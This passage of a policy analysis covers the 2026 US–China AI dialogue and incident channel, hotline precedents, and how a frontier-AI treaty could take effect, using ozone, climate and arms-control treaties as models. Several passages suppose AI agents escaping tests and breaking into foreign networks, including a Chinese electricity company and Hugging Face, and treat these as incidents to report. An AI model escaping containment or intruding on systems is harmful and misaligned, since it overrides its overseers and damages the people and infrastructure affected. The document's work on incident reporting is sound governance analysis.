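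The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. After the deal, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated his warning against a drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for the UN to have a central role (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

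### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, gave more detail about the talks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He had earlier mentioned possible protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

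Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi asks for coordination against AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control, while Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. At the summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

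Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not make clear whether the dialogue held its November session or whether the channel is working. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks they may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chip controls. Ng interviewed Chen for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), which describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

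Running AI talks alongside trade talks is risky, because a trade dispute could stop both. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China has suspended useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, it broke off climate talks and several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

### What a warning would involve

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, if an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into the network of a Chinese electricity company, it is unclear whether the two governments would use the channel or what they would tell each other.

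The US government would have to learn of an incident before it could send a warning, and American developers share information with it largely by choice. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, they may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order rules out compulsory licensing. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearing house for AI-related security weaknesses. The Treasury might therefore be well placed to send warnings, at least about cyberattacks, but a company that mistakes a runaway agent for an ordinary security problem may alert the Treasury too late.

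Officials would then have to decide how much to reveal. A useful warning would include the software flaw the agent exploited, which American intelligence agencies might also be using. China would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a spy agency caught in a foreign network could easily blame an escaped agent. A warning is therefore much more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices the intrusion, and the sender could support it with the agent's activity logs.

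Speed matters for this reason as well as for limiting the damage. The two-stage reports described earlier would suit the channel, but the first alert would have to come within hours. The recipient also has to be able to act on it. Bessent's usual counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, is responsible for trade, while the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services. A message that has to pass through several ministries in Beijing at night may not reach the electricity company in time.

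### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed on a direct line for use "in time of emergency".

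The United States and the Soviet Union did not define an emergency either when they set up their hotline. But each government agreed to keep the line working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader, and an annex specified the cables and equipment. Operators sent test messages every hour. When war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. In one, Johnson explained that American planes were flying towards a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, and were not joining the war.

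The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked with only a vague definition of an emergency because a leader knows when nuclear war is a danger. Most AI incidents will first reach an engineer or a network administrator, who will need a clearer definition to decide whether to alert someone senior. A better model may be the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments opened in 1988. Their staff work around the clock and exchange routine notices, such as those for missile launches, so a message does not itself signal a crisis.

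In 2013 the United States and Russia extended that system to cyber incidents. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, after Russian intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Such a channel can clear up a misunderstanding but does little about an attack the other government intended.

### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct phone line between their presidents. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton said the bombing was a mistake and tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The American ambassador waited about 12 hours for his first meeting with Chinese officials, and China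 held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The two defence ministries opened their own hotline in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, minutes after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused.

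Calls have sometimes helped. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley told Li that none was coming. China was probably more willing to take these calls because neither followed a collision or a death for which it wanted an apology.

| Arrangement | When to use it | Who receives the message | Record |
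|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | In an "emergency", undefined | The other leader | Leaders used it in 1967 and later crises |
| US–China defence line, 2008 | At either ministry's request | Defence officials | China refused a call in 2023 |
| US–China cyber hotline, 2015 | Disputes over requests for help with hacking | Senior officials | The talks around it lapsed after 2017 |
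| US–China AI channel, 2026 | After an "AI incident", undefined | Not announced | No known use |

The closest precedent is the cyber agreement of September 2015, in which Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also set up regular talks and a hotline. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks on American firms for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

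Specialists usually give two reasons why China does not answer hotline calls. Its officials seldom speak in a crisis before the leadership has settled on a position, and many of them think that reliable hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast, which they sometimes compare to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The second reason applies less to AI, since China loses nothing by hearing that a foreign agent is in its networks. The first applies fully, which is a good reason to let technical staff exchange alerts in an agreed format without asking for political approval each time.

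Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. He points to the agreements' emphasis on working-level and military contacts, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the memorandum leads both sides to answer each other's calls, the AI channel will also have a better chance of working.

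### From nuclear weapons to all military AI

Biden and Xi agreed earlier, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their official accounts. Neither side conceded much, because American policy already required human control and no Chinese leader would want to hand that decision to a machine. Neither country can verify the other's compliance.

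The understanding that Bessent described goes much further, since it covers every military decision that uses AI, but it is much less precise. Launching a nuclear weapon is a single decision, and it is fairly clear whether a person made it. But a ship's defences may have to choose targets within seconds, and a navy could argue that a human was "involved" because an officer switched the system on. The two governments would need to say which decisions require a person's approval each time. So far only the United States has publicly described the agreement in these terms.

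### China's rules and its new organisation

China already controls the release of AI models at home more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow "core socialist values", and any service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model is meant to refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of those it is tested on.

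Many of those questions concern politics, discrimination and other content the government wants to suppress. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Official Chinese guidance from 2024 and 2025 also discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is voluntary.

The exchange on testing that Bessent wants could therefore run into a basic disagreement about what the tests are for. American officials would gain nothing from learning how to stop a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the two sides could usefully compare how they test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or whether an agent will ignore an order to stop. They would not have to reveal the dangerous test questions, and could start by running the same harmless exercise on an open-weight model both already have.

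China presents itself abroad as a defender of the UN, where it asks for equal weight on development and security. It has also begun to build its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

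The United States is gathering supporters too. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI that favours growth. A country can join both groups, because neither requires members to give up the other's technology. But a UN body would have a better chance than the Chinese organisation of judging Chinese models credibly.

### Concern about risk, or a way to restrain a rival?

China's support for UN rules can be read as real concern. Its government tries to control what citizens read, so it has reason to fear software that escapes control. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, regulated chatbots before most democracies did, and has pressed its case in private as well as in public. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account of the September talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse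 of AI.

A UN framework also suits China's interests. Many developing countries vote with China at the UN, which gives it more influence there than in a club of rich democracies. China wants fewer controls on chips, and it can present the controls as the work of an exclusive bloc. Because China is behind, it would also gain from some limits on the leader. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty that held each country to China's present level would require the United States to give up four fifths of that power without requiring any cut from China.

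Both readings are probably right, and a negotiator does not have to choose between them. It would be more useful to find out which concessions China would make. Its developers win users abroad by publishing open-weight models, so agreeing to outside tests before publication would be a concession, as would letting foreign evaluators into a laboratory in Hangzhou. The United States could propose one of these, offer the same access at home in return, and learn more from the answer than from any speech. The Trump administration may not want to ask, because China might agree and the United States would then have to grant that access.

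Talks between technical experts could make restraint easier for both governments by giving each one evidence about escaped AI agents that it would not believe from a diplomat.

### Would a bilateral deal help the UN?

Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 that the United States and China should begin talks on AI with each other, but that the world would eventually need a global order for AI. Earlier deals between rivals have led to wider agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took 12 days to finish the 1963 test ban treaty, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together in November 2014, which helped make the Paris agreement possible a year later.

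In both cases the large powers wanted other countries to join, but the United States does not now want that for AI. If the United States and China were satisfied with a private channel, they might have less reason to pay for a UN system or give it information. Other governments would then depend on two countries that had no duty to warn them. Australia, for example, would be no better protected from American agents than it was in June.

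An agreement can also spread without a world treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and several others later made similar agreements with Moscow. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a common code for unplanned encounters.

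The AI channel could spread in the same way if the two governments published their definition of an incident and their format for warnings. They wouldn't have to publish the warnings themselves. Other countries could use the same format with Washington, Beijing or each other, and a UN office could later connect them. American officials could still call this diplomacy. If the definition stays secret, or the two governments use different ones, the UN will have to write its own.

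## Could a framework convention work without the United States?

A framework convention on frontier AI could take effect without the United States if negotiators made its conditions for entry into force easy to meet. Its members could agree on tests for the models they buy and warn one another of incidents, but they would have little say over how American laboratories train their models, or how fast. The climate treaties have survived several American departures, but the United States emits only about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide, whereas it hosts about 72% of recent AI computing power.

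### From Vienna to Montreal in 30 months

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* calls it a framework treaty, under which countries cooperate through observation, research and exchange of information. The convention did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

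In September 1987, before the Vienna Convention was in force, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. Scientists had suspected since 1974 that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but the strongest evidence that they caused the Antarctic hole came just after the negotiations ended. Governments accepted a moderate limit while the evidence was incomplete and tightened it when the evidence improved.

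The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten it quickly because of an unusual rule: once they agree to cut a listed chemical faster, the decision binds all of them without a new ratification. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The change took effect ten months later and, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, bound every party. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

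The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it obeyed the same limits. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them change their factories. China and India stayed out until governments agreed on the fund, and both joined within two years. By 2014 the fund had provided more than $3 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme. The OECD lists the protocol's four main innovations as the fund, the close use of science, the procedure for tightening limits and the handling of non-compliance. It also describes the trade restrictions as novel.

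Countries have ended more than 99% of the production and use of the controlled chemicals, and the ozone layer should recover to its 1980s level by about 2050, according to the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The largest ozone deficit over Antarctica in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO (2026)). A single year proves little, because the weather also affects the ozone hole, but the deficit has also been shrinking over the long term.

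### Why the climate treaties have done less

The UN climate convention of 1992 copied the ozone model, but its members took much longer to agree on limits and achieved much less with them.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Vienna, March 1985 | New York, May 1992 |
| First binding limits | Montreal, September 1987, 2½ years later | Kyoto, December 1997, 5½ years later |
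| Limits in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| Next major step | London, 1990: full phase-out and a fund | Paris, December 2015: a target from every country |
| How limits tighten | A joint decision binds every party | Each country chooses its own target |
| Trade with non-members | No trade in the controlled chemicals | No restriction |
| Result | More than 99% of production and use ended | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up by about two thirds since 1990 |

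The countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them, although the collapse of Soviet-era industry and purchases of foreign credits helped. The Paris agreement has probably done more. When governments adopted it, the UN estimated 3–3.5°C of warming this century. It now estimates about 2.8°C under current policies, partly because solar panels and batteries have become so cheap.

Much of the difference comes from the industries. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and nearly every country burns them. The ozone treaty's design also mattered. In 2016 its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and banned trade in them with non-members from 2033. American manufacturers wanted to keep their export markets, and in 2022 the Senate approved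 the extension by 69 votes to 27. The extension should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but its economic importance is closer to that of fossil fuels. AI companies also lack a safer substitute to sell, which DuPont had for CFCs. Compliance is harder to verify too, because an illegal training run leaves no trace in the air. With CFCs, scientists sampling the air after 2012 found more of one banned compound than there should have been and traced much of the excess to eastern China.

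### The American record on climate

The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but in July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits only for rich countries, as the Kyoto Protocol later did. President Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The American absence also gave Canada a reason to leave. Canada had ratified Kyoto but withdrew in 2011, complaining that it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China.

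The United States left the Paris agreement on 4 November 2020, returned on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to 21st Century Chronicle. It is now also leaving the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls this exit unprecedented and reports that it takes effect on 27 February 2027, a year after the formal notice. Until then the United States remains a member, though it sent no delegation to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, as Scientific American noted. Trump's January 2026 order also covered the UN's climate science panel (WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026)), one of the models for the Scientific Panel on AI.

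The United States could find it difficult to return. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, thinks a new two-thirds vote in the Senate would be nearly impossible. But the group considers the withdrawal unlawful and argues that the next president could simply reverse it. No court has settled whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still count.

The other members of a framework convention can carry on without the United States. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026) that all other nations were "stepping forward together". He has a professional duty to say so, but countries other than the United States do produce nearly nine tenths of global emissions, which supports his claim.

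### Bans that the major powers refused

Canada led the negotiations on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament forum, where any country could have blocked the ban. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but about 160 countries belong today. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines and cleared large areas of farmland. Researchers recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013.

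The ban's effect on non-members is harder to establish. Legal trade in the mines has almost stopped, and the United States has hardly used them since 1991. But the United States had already banned exports in 1992, so the treaty is not the only cause. In 2024 the United States gave mines to Ukraine, where Russia has used them on a huge scale since 2022. Casualties worldwide rose above 6,000 in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland then left the treaty because they feared Russia. Finland, which with Norway now leads the call for control of frontier AI, had concluded that it could not safely give up a weapon its neighbour kept. Countries may reason the same way about military AI.

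The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons changed even less outside its membership. At the UN, 122 countries voted for it, and it took effect in January 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine nuclear powers or the members of NATO have. Members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the new treaty also obliges them to help victims of nuclear tests and forbids them to host another country's weapons. No nuclear power has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty, though some banks and pension funds have cited it when they sold shares in weapons makers.

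A convention on frontier AI without the United States and China could end up in the same position, with members promising to control something that few of them have. But unlike nuclear missiles, American AI is sold to people in countries such as Kenya and Norway, and governments can set conditions for what companies sell in their countries.

### Who could hold up an AI treaty?

A treaty's text sets how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and sometimes which ones. The landmine ban needed 40 ratifications and the nuclear ban 50, from any countries. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests needs all 44 countries on a list, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, and thirty years later it is still not in force. But its supporters have built most of its worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring facilities, which shows that technical work can begin before a treaty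 takes effect.

Kyoto's negotiators chose a double condition. At least 55 states had to ratify, and they had to include industrial countries with at least 55% of those countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The shares were as follows:

| Country or group | Share of industrial countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| EU (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
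| Others | 13.8% |

Without the United States, the other countries could reach at most 63.9%, and without Russia as well, only 46.5%, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Russia waited until the EU had agreed to terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization, and ratified in November 2004. Kyoto took effect three months later, more than seven years after its adoption.

For AI, negotiators could use computing power instead of emissions. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, as estimated from customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. About 18% is left for everyone else. Without the United States, then, the most that all other countries could reach is 28%:

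| Share of computing power required | Could it take effect without the US? | Who could block it | Least share covered at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Yes, even without China | Neither the US nor China | 15% |
| 25% | Only if China joined | The US and China, if both stayed out | 25% |
| 55% | No | The US | 55% |
| 95% | No | The US or China | 95% |

Any threshold above 28%, including Kyoto's 55%, would therefore give Washington a veto. A threshold of 18% or less would let the rest of the world go ahead without either power, but at least 82% of the computing power would then be outside the treaty. Even 15% would be hard to reach, because countries with five sixths of the remaining computing power would have to join.

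The true coverage could be even lower. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Other countries mostly use their chips for other purposes, so a treaty might cover 18% of the chips but hardly any frontier training.

The estimates are also uncertain, and depend on what the treaty counts. If it counted chips by owner, a data centre that Microsoft runs in Norway would count as American. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and its later figures. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure harder to estimate. The shares could change too, although Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* still puts the US share at a little under 70%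 in 2031, with China at about 15%, Europe at 5% and other countries at 11%. Kyoto avoided arguments over changing shares by fixing a year and attaching a table, and an AI treaty could do the same.

A single threshold for entry into force is probably a mistake. The convention and a protocol on incident reports could take effect after any 40 countries ratify them, since warnings are useful even among a few members. A protocol limiting training could require ratification by countries with more than 90% of computing power, so that neither the United States nor China had to accept limits before the other did. That protocol might never take effect, but the convention and the incident protocol could operate without it.

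### The Council of Europe's convention

An existing treaty on AI can take effect without the United States. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If all four came this December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

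An easy entry condition therefore does not guarantee speed. Neither Britain nor Norway has ratified the convention in more than two years. Norway has no obvious objection, since it promised when signing to apply the convention's principles to private companies.

The text in the Council of Europe (2024) treaty series protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its gaps are largest where frontier AI is most dangerous:

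- National defence is outside its scope, and a country need not apply it to AI that protects its national security interests.
- It does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Countries must address the risks from private companies, but they may choose between the convention's own rules and "other appropriate measures".

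Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the convention's treatment of private companies partly to the circumstances of the negotiations. The United States had pressed to limit the treaty's reach over companies. The final text lets each party choose how to cover them, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The EU has chosen to apply the principles to companies in its market through the AI Act, so the convention adds few new duties for companies there.

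The research exemption might have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, since the company was still training and testing them. A lawyer could argue that it didn't, because tests from which agents escape could interfere with people's rights. Even if the exemption applies, Article 25 requires parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. It also encourages them to include countries outside the convention. A group of members could build an incident-reporting system on this article without writing a new treaty.

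The convention is a poor basis for a larger agreement. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit collectively. A country that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

### What a coalition could do alone

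Singapore's foreign minister, who raised the idea of a UN convention, does not expect it to stop the AI race. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports him saying that it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wants testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene. A coalition without the United States could put much of this in place for the models its members use.

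The coalition could start with a common test. Suppose each of the 32 states behind the Finnish and Norwegian call required its own evaluation, at the illustrative price of $5 million used earlier. A developer would pay $160 million to sell in all of them, but only $5 million if the states accepted one another's results. The coalition would then offer developers a saving, as well as using the allies' power as customers.

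An AI coalition would be unwise to copy the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. Members of the ozone treaty could buy CFCs from one another, but a coalition that refused all American models would have few good ones left. It should judge models regardless of the developer's nationality, so that an American company could comply even though its government had not joined. This approach would also be easier to defend under world trade rules, which allow safety requirements but restrict discrimination between countries.

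Companies have accepted foreign rules without a treaty before. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in it to customers worldwide because one system was simpler to run than two. A developer might similarly use the safer version of a model everywhere, because training a separate one for each market would be wasteful. But it could also leave a small market, or sell a weaker model there, so the coalition would need large members.

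Tests for market access would miss models that a developer uses only internally, and could not stop people from downloading open-weight models from abroad. But the coalition could make incident reports a condition of sale. A developer that wanted to sell in Australia would have to report any serious escape by its agents, including one in a Californian laboratory involving a model it never sold. Enforcement would be imperfect because the coalition could not search the laboratory, but a company that hid an incident would risk its business in every member country if a victim or an employee revealed it.

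More members would make the system much better at detecting incidents. Suppose an escaped agent breaks into computers in five countries chosen at random from the UN's 193 members. The chance that at least one of those countries belongs to the coalition is 60% if the coalition has 32 members, and more than 97% if it has 100. The real figures would differ, because agents do not choose targets at random and a victim may not notice the break-in. A poor country with few computer security staff would add more to the network if the coalition paid for more of them. The Montreal Protocol's fund suggests that such help also persuades countries to join.

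The coalition should send its warnings to American agencies even while the United States stays outside the convention, because those agencies are best placed to make the developer act. The United States would benefit without joining, but withholding a warning to punish it would also endanger the coalition's own members.

### Terms that would let the United States join later

Separate protocols would let a president accept incident reporting, probably without asking the Senate, and leave limits on training until later. The coalition could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that obey the same rules. If Congress created a regulator with equally strict tests, the coalition would accept its results. American developers would not need a second test, and the United States would in practice be part of the system before formally joining.

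The rules for leaving matter as well. Under the Paris agreement, no country could give notice in the first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Joe Biden. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. The three-year wait had run out by Trump's second term, so his next withdrawal took only a year. An AI convention could apply the waiting period to each country from the day it joins. That would better protect other members against a change of American president, but it might also make a president more reluctant to join.

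Weakening the rules in advance to attract the United States has a poor record. The Reagan administration rejected the UN's 1982 law of the sea convention over its rules for deep-sea mining. Governments rewrote those rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. The Council of Europe's negotiators also made concessions to the United States, which has so far signed their AI convention but not ratified it. A coalition could write any concessions into a separate protocol that takes effect only when the United States ratifies the convention. Members would keep the stronger rules until then.
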